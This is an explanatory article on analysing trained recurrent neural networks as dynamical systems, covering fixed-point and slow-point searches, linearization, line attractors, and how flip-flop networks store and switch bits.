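# Explaining trained recurrent networks as dynamical systems: fixed points, attractors and algorithmic tasks

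## What does it mean to explain a recurrent network as a dynamical system?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only record of earlier items. Engineers use RNNs on text, speech and other sequential data, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. In both fields, training adjusts the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) until its outputs are correct. People can train a network this way without knowing how it does the task.

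One way to explain a recurrent network is to treat it as a dynamical system, which Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define as a set of variables together with all the rules that determine how they evolve in time. The mathematics of such systems is much older than neural networks, and it has terms for where a system settles, what drives it away from a state, and how fast.

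### The update

Every RNN has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $x_t$ is the input at that step, and $F$ is the same function every time. A separate readout, usually a linear one, turns the state into an output. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, call a network static if it is a memoryless map from input to output, and dynamical if it has an internal state that evolves under a transition rule and influences later outputs. The past affects an RNN only through $h$. If two different histories leave it in exactly the same state, it will respond identically from then on, so a network that needs to tell the histories apart has to keep them apart in its state.

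The plain or "vanilla" RNN uses

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

Here $W$ is the matrix of recurrent weights, $U$ the matrix of input weights and $b$ a vector of constants. The function tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. With 100 units, $W$ alone has 10,000 entries, and reading them one by one rarely explains much.

A plain RNN recomputes its whole state at every step, which makes it awkward to keep anything for long. Gated networks add a way to leave parts of the state alone. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does it like this:

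$$z_t = \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r)$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + U_h x_t + b_h)$$
$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The function $\sigma$ returns values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde h_t$, and the update gate $z_t$ controls how far the candidate replaces the old state. Where an entry of $z_t$ is near 0, the unit simply copies its previous value. (Some authors swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$.)

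The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older gated design, carries two vectors, a hidden state and a memory cell. At each step, a forget gate scales down what the cell holds, an input gate scales the new content that the network adds to it, and an output gate sets how much of the cell reaches the hidden state. With the forget gate fully open and the input gate shut, the cell keeps its contents unchanged. With both open, it can add a fixed amount at every step, so its values can grow without bound, whereas a tanh unit stays between −1 and 1. A dynamical analysis of an LSTM has to combine the cell and the hidden state into one state vector.

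### States, fixed points and eigenvalues

For a network of $N$ units, each possible hidden state is a point in an $N$-dimensional state space, and the network traces a trajectory through this space as it runs. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, introduce the idea with a frictionless pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. In a plot of position against velocity, an arrow at each point shows where the pendulum would go next. Together, the arrows form a flow field that summarises the pendulum's behaviour from any starting state. A push with a finger acts as an input that moves the pendulum onto another trajectory, and the same flow field applies afterwards.

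We can illustrate most of the vocabulary of dynamical systems with a network that has no input and whose state is a single number, updated by $h \to \lambda h$.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a state of 8 becomes 4, then 2, then 1, and continues towards 0. The state 0 is a fixed point, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. It is also an attractor, because nearby states converge to it. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the state 0 is still a fixed point, but it is now a repeller, because nearby states move away from it. A state of 0.01, for example, grows to about 0.58 in ten steps. With $\lambda = 1$, every state is a fixed point, so the network holds whatever value it starts with.

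With an input $x$ at each step, the update becomes $h \to \lambda h + x$. At $\lambda = 1$ the state is a running sum of the inputs. At $\lambda = 0.5$ each input's effect halves with every step. The time constant, $-1/\ln|\lambda|$, is the number of steps a value takes to decay by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). It is 1.4 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$, about 100 for $\lambda = 0.99$, and infinite for $\lambda = 1$.

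A state made of two numbers allows more kinds of fixed point. The map $(a, b) \to (0.5a, 1.5b)$ has a saddle point at the origin, which attracts along $a$ and repels along $b$. The map $(a, b) \to (0.5a, b)$ has a line of fixed points where $a = 0$. A state that starts elsewhere moves toward the line and keeps its value of $b$. This is a line attractor, the simplest continuous attractor, and it can store a quantity such as a position or an amount of evidence. A closed ring of attracting fixed points can store an angle.

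A limit cycle is an isolated closed trajectory. The pendulum's swings are not limit cycles, because without friction every size of swing is its own closed loop, and a push moves the pendulum permanently from one loop to another. Trajectories near a stable limit cycle converge to the loop, so the system returns to the same rhythm after a small push.

Real networks have many dimensions and a nonlinear $F$, but close to a fixed point $h^*$ they behave almost linearly. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the hidden state, taken at $h^*$, and a small displacement $\delta$ from the fixed point evolves as $\delta_t \approx J \delta_{t-1}$. An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction that $J$ only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. Along each such direction the network repeats the one-number example. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than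 1 in size, the fixed point is an attractor; if some are smaller and some larger, it is a saddle. Complex eigenvalues add rotation. (Much of the neuroscience literature writes $dh/dt = F(h, x)$ in continuous time. A fixed point is then a state where $F$ is zero, and a direction decays when the real part of its eigenvalue is negative.)

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this step. It says that near a fixed point with no eigenvalue of size exactly 1, the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation. But a perfect memory for a continuous value needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't cover that case. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this gap and reports that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

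Trained networks seldom have an eigenvalue of exactly 1. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that a true fixed point holds a state for infinite time, while training covers only a finite period. An eigenvalue of 0.999 shrinks a stored value by 2% over 20 steps, which may be adequate for a 20-step task. So researchers also look for slow points, which are states that change very little on the time scale of the task.

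### What counts as an explanation

Consider a network with one unit and the update $h_t = \tanh(1.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$. Its task is the one-bit flip-flop, in which the output should show the sign of the most recent input pulse.

With no input, this network has fixed points at about −0.86, 0 and 0.86. The derivative of the update is 1.5 at 0, so that point repels nearby states, and about 0.39 at the outer two, so they attract nearby states. The two attractors hold the bit, and 0 is the boundary between them. A positive pulse flips the bit from negative to positive only if it carries the state past 0, which from −0.86 takes a pulse larger than about 1.29. As this predicts, a pulse of 1 fails, moving the state only to −0.28, from where it falls back to −0.86. A pulse of 2 succeeds, moving the state to 0.61, from where it rises to 0.86.

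That is a small but complete explanation in this tradition, with a few dynamical objects, an account of how inputs move the state among them, and a prediction that could have turned out wrong. In a network of several hundred units, the objects are harder to find and require a numerical search, which the next section describes, but the explanation has the same form. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, call the fixed points a "skeleton" of the high-dimensional dynamics. They traced particular pieces of the dynamics to clusters of units, then tested their account by lesioning single clusters, which impaired some tasks but not others.

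Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) separate three levels in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*. The computation is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the system must achieve. The algorithm is the set of rules that achieves it, and in their view the dynamics supply those rules. The implementation is the underlying physical or numerical machinery. Fixed points and attractors belong to the algorithm. Which weights produce them is a separate question, closer to circuit analysis, which traces how particular weights and units combine to compute an output.

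Nobody can observe a brain's dynamics directly, and Versteeg and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce recorded activity almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. This is much less of a problem with an artificial network, because the researcher has $F$ itself and can start it from any state with any input. Plots can still be misleading, since they usually show only two or three dimensions out of hundreds. Vyas and colleagues advise doing any quantitative analysis in enough dimensions to capture nearly all the variance.

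Inputs also complicate explanations based on attractors. Ashwin, Fadera and Postlethwaite, in *Network attractors and nonlinear dynamics of neural computation*, observe that attractors explain a system well when it runs without input, but that a system usually needs input to compute. The standard solution is to define a fixed point relative to an input. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) writes the condition as $x^* = f(x^*, u)$, where $x^*$ is the state and $u$ is a given input. Each constant input then defines its own dynamical system with its own fixed points. This definition suits tasks in which the input stays constant for a while and then switches, like those of Driscoll and colleagues, or arrives in brief pulses with no input in between. It suits text much less well, because the input is a new word at every step.

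### From designed attractors to trained networks

Neuroscientists had been explaining memory with attractors for decades before they could train networks to perform chosen tasks. In those earlier models, theorists chose the attractors and then worked out weights that would produce them. The best-known is the Hopfield network, which Khona and Fiete describe as storing patterns of activity by having units that are active together excite each other and inhibit the rest. If there aren't too many stored patterns, each becomes an attractor, and a corrupted version of a pattern flows back to the original. Because the weights are symmetric (the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$ equals the one from $j$ to $i$), the network has an energy function, and its state changes in ways that lower that energy.

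Continuous attractors required more careful design. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, proposed that the brain remembers horizontal eye position as a point on an attractive line of fixed points, in a network of the brainstem and cerebellum. In a linear network, such a line exists only if positive feedback exactly cancels the natural decay of activity, which is the $\lambda = 1$ case again. Seung suggested that learning mechanisms tune the feedback this precisely. Other designs build a continuous symmetry into the weights, so that shifting every unit along by one place leaves the connections unchanged. Khona and Fiete note that if this symmetry is corrupted enough, the continuum breaks up into separate attractors.

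RNNs had a reputation for being hard to train, and Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* lists the methods that changed this. In the echo-state networks of Jaeger and Haas (2004), the random recurrent connections stay fixed and training adjusts only a set of output units, whose activity feeds back into the network. Sussillo and Abbott (2009) derived the FORCE rule for training such networks while they operate in the chaotic regime. Martens and Sutskever (2011) trained all the weights, using a second-order optimisation method with gradients backpropagated through time.

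Training methods specify what a network should do but not how it should do it. The Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks* compares this, roughly, to understanding the laws of evolution without understanding the biology of a specific organism. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak proposed finding a trained network's fixed and slow points, which nobody had designed, and inferring the network's mechanism from them. This offered neuroscience a source of new hypotheses. *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* cites an early example, in which analysis of a trained network revealed a previously unknown mechanism for selecting which sensory stimulus to integrate. The mechanism was consistent with data from monkeys.

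### Why the tasks are simple

Four kinds of task come up again and again in this work:

- Flip-flop memory. The network remembers the last pulse on each of several input channels. With $k$ channels it has to keep $2^k$ situations apart, so eight for three channels.
- Integration. It adds up a stream of inputs and reports the total or its sign, for which it needs something close to a continuous value.
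- Counting. It checks, for instance, whether a string of a's precedes an equally long string of b's. The number of distinct states it needs grows with the longest string.
- Sequence recall. It reads a list of symbols and later reproduces it in order. For lists of length $L$ over an alphabet of $K$ symbols, there are $K^L$ lists to tell apart.

In each case the researcher knows before analysing the network what any correct solution must store, and often knows one or two ways of storing it. This makes it possible to detect when a proposed mechanism is wrong. For example, a three-bit flip-flop must store eight combinations of bits, so if an analysis found only five stable states, either the analysis or the network would be wrong. Researchers don't have this kind of knowledge in advance for language. *Understanding trained recurrent neural networks* (Barak, 2016) presented detailed analysis of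 very simple tasks as a route towards a general theory of trained networks.

It was unclear from the start whether this approach would work beyond simple tasks. Sussillo and Barak's examples were a three-bit flip-flop, a sine-wave generator and a moving average of the last two pulses, and none involved counting or sequence recall. They called these tasks "intentionally simple" and expected the method's reach to depend on the task, since the task influences how many dimensions the network's activity occupies. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) gave some encouragement by finding low-dimensional, interpretable dynamics in networks that judge the sentiment of real text, though this task also turns out to be largely a matter of adding things up.

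## How are fixed points found, and what does linearization show?

The one-unit flip-flop has three fixed points, which are the solutions of a single equation. In a network of 200 units, a fixed point has to satisfy 200 nonlinear equations at once, and no formula gives the solutions. Attractors are still easy to find, usually by holding the input constant and running the network until its state stops changing. Running the dynamics backwards finds repellers in the same way.

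Running the network forward or backward in time does not find saddle points, since almost every trajectory that passes near a saddle leaves it in both directions. But saddles are often of interest, because a saddle with a single unstable direction can gather trajectories from a large region of state space and send each of them to one of two attractors. Sussillo and Barak designed their method to find saddles as well as attractors and repellers.

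### Minimizing the speed

Sussillo and Barak work in continuous time, where $dh/dt = F(h, x)$ and $F$ is the velocity of the state. They define

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(h, x)|^2$$

with the input $x$ held constant. This is half the squared speed, which is also the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass, and it equals zero only at a fixed point. For a network that updates in discrete steps, $F$ gives the next state, so the distance moved in one step takes the place of the velocity:

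$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|h - F(h, x)|^2$$

The search then goes as follows.

1. Run the trained network on typical trials and save the states that it passes through.
2. Choose the input to hold constant. For tasks with brief pulses this is usually zero. If an input stays on throughout the trial, use its actual value.
3. Pick a saved state at random and adjust it to reduce $q$, leaving the weights alone.
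4. Repeat from many other saved states, because $q$ has many minima and each run finds only one of them. Merge the duplicates.
5. Sort the results. If $q$ is as small as the optimizer's precision allows, the point is a fixed point. If the optimizer gets stuck at a higher value, the point is a local minimum of speed, which Sussillo and Barak call a ghost. To collect slow points more generally, they stop each run as soon as $q$ falls below a chosen cutoff.
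6. Compute the Jacobian $J$ at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Minimizing $q$ finds saddles because every fixed point is a minimum of $q$, whether or not the dynamics are stable there. The matrix of second derivatives of $q$ at a fixed point is $J^\top J$, which has no negative eigenvalues whatever the eigenvalues of $J$ are. (Sussillo and Barak also use $J^\top J$ away from fixed points, as a cheap approximation that speeds up the optimizer.)

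The Jacobian in the last step is easy to compute. For the plain RNN it is

$$J_{ij} = (1 - h_i^{*2})\, W_{ij}$$

so each unit's incoming weights shrink according to how close the unit is to its limits of −1 and 1. A fully saturated unit drops out of the linear system. This is why one weight matrix can produce an attractor in one place and a saddle in another.

### A two-dimensional example

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system whose state is a pair of numbers:

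$$\dot x_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1/2 - x_2$$

Both velocities are zero at $(0, 0)$, $(1, ½)$ and $(-1, -½)$. The Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -2x_1x_2 & 1 - x_1^2 \\ 1/2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $(0,0)$ the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. One is positive and one is negative, so this point is a saddle. At each of the other two points both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors.

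The network's dynamics carry the state $(0.2, 0.1)$ away from the saddle and on to the attractor at $(1, ½)$, but gradient descent on $q$ from the same state ends at the saddle. Only the endpoint of the optimizer's path matters, because the network would never follow that path.

The right eigenvectors of $J$ (solutions of $Jr = \lambda r$) give the directions in which the state moves. At the saddle, the state escapes along $(1, 0.37)$ and approaches along $(1, -1.37)$. The left eigenvectors (solutions of $\ell^\top J = \lambda \ell^\top$) show how much a push contributes to each motion. The left eigenvector for the unstable direction is about $(1, 0.73)$, so a small push $(p_1, p_2)$ away from the saddle leads to the attractor on the right if $p_1 + 0.73\,p_2$ is positive, and to the one on the left if it is negative. For example, a push of $(0.1, -0.2)$ gives about −0.05, so the state ends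 up on the left even though the push moved it to the right.

The left and right eigenvectors of a symmetric Jacobian coincide, but trained networks rarely have symmetric Jacobians. The direction along which a network holds a value can therefore differ from the direction in which an input must push the network's state to change that value.

### Linearizing where nothing is fixed

Near any state $h^*$, fixed or not, the velocity has the Taylor expansion

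$$F(h^* + \delta) = F(h^*) + J\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta F''(h^*)\,\delta + \dots$$

Linearization is reasonable when the middle term is the largest. Sussillo and Barak write this as two inequalities:

$$|J\delta| > |F(h^*)|$$
$$|J\delta| > \left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta F''(h^*)\,\delta\right|$$

The first inequality requires the linear term to exceed the velocity at $h^*$, and the second requires it to exceed the curvature term. At a fixed point the velocity is zero, so $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. At a slow point, the first inequality sets a minimum size for $\delta$ and the second sets a maximum, so linearization works only in a shell around the point. The shell's inner radius shrinks as the velocity at $h^*$ approaches zero.

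Their example of a ghost shows what this looks like:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2 - (x_1^2 + 1/4 + a), \qquad \dot x_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

The system has two fixed points when $a$ is below zero. They merge at $a = 0$ and disappear when $a$ is above zero, but $q$ still has a local minimum at $(½, ½ + a/2)$. The Jacobian there has eigenvalues 0, along $(1, 1)$, and −2, along $(1, -1)$. (The paper mistakenly gives the second as −√2.) Nearby states therefore converge quickly onto a common path and then drift slowly along it.

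With $a = 0.3$, consider a displacement of $s$ in $x_1$ and $-s$ in $x_2$. The first inequality holds for $s$ above 0.075 and the second for $s$ below about 2.8, so the linear description of the convergence is valid over a wide range. Along $(1, 1)$ the linear term is zero, so the first inequality fails at every distance. At any smooth local minimum of $q$ that is not a fixed point, $J^\top F = 0$ with $F$ nonzero, so the Jacobian must have a zero eigenvalue. Linearization at a ghost can describe how states arrive there, but how they leave depends on the constant and curvature terms.

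### Two trained networks

The sine-wave generator was a hard test because its activity stays far from any fixed point. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time, set by a constant input. They searched separately at each input value and found a fixed point in the middle of every oscillation. The four slowest oscillations also had a second fixed point outside the loop. Each of these fixed points exists only when its input is present.

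All 51 central points had two unstable dimensions and 198 stable ones. The two unstable eigenvalues formed a complex pair $\alpha \pm i\omega$, which describes a rotation at $\omega$ radians per unit of time. In every case, $\omega$ was close to the target frequency. Sussillo and Barak also checked their second inequality along the trajectories and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one.

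That is good evidence that the fixed points explain the frequencies, but they can't explain the amplitude. In the linear system, an unstable rotation spirals outwards forever, while the network's sine wave keeps an amplitude of 1. A nonlinear effect must stop the growth, and a comparison with the quadratic term alone misses any contribution from the cubic and higher terms.

The other test was a moving average. A network with 100 units received one-second pulses with values between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds, and had to output the average of the last two, which requires remembering two continuous values. Training produced a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, whereas a designer might build a plane of fixed points with one dimension for each value. At each slow point, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 modes decayed quickly.

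The search also found two points on the sheet with $q$ around $10^{-21}$, which Sussillo and Barak treat as true fixed points while conceding that they could be ghosts. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds, these two points organised the state's slow drift along the sheet. The drift is too slow to matter on a normal trial, which lasts about 30 seconds.

They then tried replacing the network with its linearizations. At every time step, they computed the next state using the linear system at the closest of 2,000 slow points. After a new pulse, the network has to store the pulse's value as the latest input and shift the previous latest value into the other slot. The linear version's mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new value and 0.074 for the shift. Only the first error is small compared with the variance of the pulse values, which is 0.33. The full network still ran during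 the pulse itself, which helped the linear version, and the linear systems took over only for the 20 seconds afterwards.

Sussillo and Barak also added random noise to the recurrent weights, which made the network's state move faster at every point on the sheet and caused the output to drift. The search still found the sheet in roughly the same place, and the network's average error stayed below 0.01.

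### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem covers

In continuous time, the Hartman–Grobman theorem applies at fixed points where no eigenvalue of the linearization has zero real part. It guarantees a continuous, invertible change of coordinates near the point that turns the nonlinear dynamics into the linear ones. The linearization can therefore be used to classify the point as an attractor, a repeller or a saddle, and to count its unstable directions.

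The theorem does not give the size of the region where it holds. It also does not distinguish a flow that spirals into a point from one that heads straight in, because a continuous change of coordinates can turn one into the other. Frequencies and time constants come from the Taylor expansion instead, and are reliable only for small enough displacements from the fixed point.

The theorem also doesn't cover how fixed points connect. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that a region where linearization holds can't contain several isolated fixed points or a periodic orbit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a switch between two attractors or the steady oscillation of the sine-wave generator, and researchers have to simulate these. Sussillo and Barak, for example, started a network just off its saddles, along their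 unstable directions, and recorded where its state went.

Slow points aren't covered at all. Marraffa and colleagues say that linear approximations are valid near fixed points but not near slow points, which seems to contradict Sussillo and Barak's inequalities. I don't think there is

 a real conflict here. The inequalities support short-term predictions within a limited shell of states, and they don't establish that anything permanent, such as an attractor, exists there.

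### Missed points and arbitrary tolerances

Minimizing $q$ is still the standard procedure for finding fixed points, and Al Mubasher and Awad present it as such in their 2026 survey. Golub and Sussillo's *FixedPointFinder* (2018) toolbox makes the search easy to run, though it can still miss fixed points. They released it for networks built in TensorFlow, and its README, as reproduced on ecosyste.ms, now lists PyTorch as well.

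The fixed points a search finds depend largely on its starting states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six starting states for each of a network's two rhythms, consisting of the rhythm's average activity and five slightly perturbed copies of it. This is a sensible way to find a fixed point near each rhythm, but it can miss others elsewhere. Using more starting states helps but can't prove that every fixed point has been found.

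In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) instead try to find all of a network's fixed points by following directional fibers. A directional fiber is the set of states at which the velocity is a multiple of one chosen vector. This set is normally a curve, and it contains every fixed point because zero velocity is a multiple of any vector. In the two-dimensional example, choosing the $x_1$ direction gives the line $x_2 = x_1/2$, which passes through all three fixed points. In larger networks the set can consist of several separate curves, so following one of them may miss some fixed points.

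Tolerances vary widely. *JEDI* (2026) used a cutoff of $10^{-15}$ for a network trained on a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for a model of motor cortex recordings. The default in canns, a software library, is $10^{-12}$. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) instead kept the 100 slowest of about 1,000 candidates from each memory period, a rule that returns 100 "slow points" even if none of the candidates is slow.

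A cutoff on $q$ is easier to judge when converted into a drift speed, $\sqrt{2q}$. In the moving-average network, a point with $q = 10^{-4}$ moves at 0.014 per second. Over a 30-second trial it would travel 0.42 at that speed, which may well be enough to spoil a memory. With $q = 10^{-10}$ it would travel 0.0004. Sussillo and Barak used both cutoffs on this network, the loose one to map the sheet and the strict one for the linear replacement. They describe the strict one as a compromise, because a lower cutoff improves each linearization but leaves parts of the sheet without points.

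### Training a network together with its linearization

Even when all the fixed points are known, it can be unclear which one to linearize around if the state lies between them. Researchers usually choose the nearest, which may not be the right one. Errors also build up when the linear system computes each prediction from its previous one. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo's *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* addresses both problems by training a network together with a linear approximation of it, which they call a JSLDS.

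The approximation has its own state $a_t$. A small additional network $E$ takes the previous state and returns an expansion point $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$, and the state then follows the RNN's linearization around that point:

$$a_t - e_t = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(a_{t-1} - e_t) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(x_t - x^*)$$

Both matrices contain derivatives of the RNN, evaluated at $e_t$ and a reference input $x^*$. The first is the usual Jacobian, and the second describes how a change in the input affects the RNN. Training minimizes four quantities together: the RNN's error on the task, the linear system's error on the task, how far the RNN would move each expansion point in one step, and the distance between the two systems' states. If this succeeds, $E$ gives a fixed or slow point for any state without a separate search.

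Smith and colleagues tested the JSLDS on a 3-bit flip-flop and on a task where the context determines which of two inputs to add up. The JSLDS tracked its RNN through whole trials with less error than standard linearization had on an ordinary RNN, even though they gave the standard method the true previous state at every step. They also fitted a model containing a JSLDS to recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so one linear system could describe the model's dynamics.

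Training an RNN together with a JSLDS can change how the RNN solves a task. An ordinary network solved the flip-flop task with stable fixed points and saddles between them, while the co-trained network used fixed points that were only marginally stable. The same change occurred when co-training started from the ordinary network's trained weights. Part of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from the RNN becoming easier to linearize, which is more useful for building an interpretable network than for explaining an existing one. On the context task, co-training left the solution largely unchanged.

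### When activity stays far from fixed points

Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, raise the more basic objection that many networks never settle, and others do the important part of the computation before they settle. Random networks are an extreme case. Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated where the fixed points of a standard chaotic network lie, and found them in a different shell of state space from the activity. Training may well change this, but the result means that a fixed point's existence is no evidence that the network uses it.

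Pellegrino and Chadwick instead follow the actual trajectories and measure how far apart two slightly different inputs drive the state. They still use the Jacobian, but evaluate it along the trajectory. They prove that if the inputs vary in $m$ ways, the states lie on a surface of at most $m + 1$ dimensions, with time as the extra dimension. In a network that had to ignore one of its inputs, the surface gradually shrank along the direction of that input. The method describes what information about its inputs a network retains and loses over time, whether or not its state settles.

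Koopman methods look for a single linear description of all the activity. They rest on a theorem that any nonlinear system has an exact linear description in terms of functions of its state, though usually infinitely many functions are necessary. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, approximate this by recording hidden states, expressing them in their principal components, and finding the matrix that best predicts each state from the one before. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this matrix has a memory horizon

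$$\tau = \frac{\ln \epsilon}{\ln|\lambda|}$$

which is the number of steps until its contribution shrinks to a fraction $\epsilon$. In a 256-unit GRU that classified film reviews, they found four eigenvalues above 0.99 in size, with horizons of roughly 800 steps or more for $\epsilon = 0.01$. Earlier fixed-point analysis of this task had found a single slow mode.

I am cautious about treating the four modes as a correction. The fit leaves out the inputs, so its eigenvalues mix the network's own dynamics with regularities in the text. Naiman and Azencot also padded the reviews to 1,000 steps, and some of the slow modes may reflect the network's response to padding. A single matrix acting on the state also can't have two isolated attractors, so this version of the method can't describe something like a flip-flop.

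Marraffa and colleagues build reduced models that keep the nonlinearity but have fewer dimensions. They start from a fixed point and select its slowest or unstable eigenvectors, which span a line or a plane. In the linearized system, a trajectory that starts in this plane stays in it. Under certain conditions on the eigenvalues, the full network has a curved surface with the same property, which touches the plane at the fixed point and extends well beyond the region where linearization holds. They simulate the network, then fit one polynomial to the shape of the surface and another to the motion on it.

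For a 100-unit sine-wave generator, the method gave a two-variable model with an attracting limit cycle, which explains the steady amplitude that linearization couldn't. With a target of 1.9 Hz, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 Hz and the full network at 1.91 Hz. Individual trajectories matched less well, with a mean reconstruction error of about 0.5, compared with 0.03 for a one-variable model of a decision-making network. The method was also used to dispute whether one well-known network contains a ring attractor.

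Building a reduced model still requires finding at least one fixed point to start from. The analyst also has to choose the number of dimensions and the polynomial order, then check the model against trajectories not used in the fit.

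## How does a trained network store bits and switch between them?

The one-unit flip-flop stores its bit as one of two attractors, and its recurrent weight determines how stable they are. Raising the weight from 1.5 to 2 makes the update $h \to \tanh(2h + u)$, where $u$ is the input. The stable states move out to about −0.96 and 0.96, and the slope there falls from 0.39 to 0.17, so a small disturbance dies out faster. The slope at the unstable state, 0, is 2.

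Flipping the bit from the lower state to the upper one now takes a one-step pulse larger than about 1.92, compared with 1.29 before. The stronger weight protects the bit better but makes it harder to rewrite.

A pulse close to the threshold leaves the unit near its unstable state, where it moves slowly before settling. After a pulse of 1.90, the unit is at −0.015 and takes about eight steps to fall back to −0.94. After a pulse of 1.93, it is at 0.015 and takes just as long to rise to 0.94. In a larger network, researchers can look for the same slow movement to locate the boundary between two memories.

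### Three bits in a thousand units

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 tanh units on the three-bit flip-flop, with pulses of +1 or −1 arriving at random times. They used the FORCE rule, which changed only the 3,000 output weights. Because the outputs fed back into the network, changing these weights was enough to reshape its dynamics.

The search for fixed points started from 600 states that the network passed through while making every transition between memories. From each one, it minimized the speed at which the network's state changes, with the input set to zero. It found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Two have four unstable dimensions each. The other 16 are saddles with one unstable dimension and 999 stable ones.

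The eight memories are like the corners of a cube. Flipping one bit moves the state along an edge, and 12 edges with two directions each give 24 such transitions. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just to either side of a saddle, its state moved to a memory at one end or the other. Some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with networks designed to store eight patterns, which have no such redundant saddles.

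The network also didn't learn three separate one-bit memories. Three copies of the single unit above would have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points: 8 attractors, 12 saddles with one unstable dimension, 6 with two, and 1 point that repels in all three.

Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network uses its saddles. They chose the transition from $(-1,-1,-1)$ to $(1,-1,-1)$ and raised the height of the pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer and closer to the saddle until it crossed to the new memory. The pulse pushes the state in a direction largely separate from the three dimensions in which the memories differ most, so most of the movement between memories happens after the pulse ends, as the network relaxes.

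This is good evidence for the role of that saddle, though they report the test for only one of the 24 transitions. They found "no obvious utility" for the two points with four unstable dimensions, whose outgoing trajectories seem to connect three memories.

The list of 26 points can't be complete either. The state of this network always flows inward from far away, so by the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, if no fixed point has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, the points with an even number of unstable dimensions must outnumber those with an odd number by one. Three separate units have 14 even points and 13 odd ones. Sussillo and Barak found 10 even points and 16 odd ones, so at least seven more even points must exist. Their search started only from states that the network visits during the task, so the missing points presumably lie elsewhere and may not affect the task.

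An input can also switch a memory by removing the attractor that holds it. In the single unit, the lower stable state disappears when a constant input exceeds about 0.53, and the unit then rises, however slowly. *Memory flows* (2026) analyses Hopfield networks, designed rather than trained, that recall memories in sequence this way. The network stays at a memory while the input supports it strongly. When the support drops below a threshold, an escape direction opens, and the state moves to another memory if the input supports one strongly enough. If it supports none, the state decays to the origin. In a flip-flop, the pulse is brief, so the outcome depends on the saddles that exist without input.

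### Attractors as the states of a machine

The flip-flop behaves like a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Each state has an output, which may be only "accept" or "reject". The three-bit flip-flop has eight states and six possible pulses, if only one channel fires at a time. That makes 48 transitions, of which 24 flip a bit and 24 leave the memory unchanged.

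Researchers noticed in the late 1980s that recurrent networks resemble automata. As *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) recounts, Giles and colleagues proposed in 1991 to extract an automaton from a network by clustering its hidden states and treating each cluster as one state of the automaton. This worked very well on small artificial languages. In 1996 Casey proved that an RNN that robustly learns a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its state space to match the automaton.

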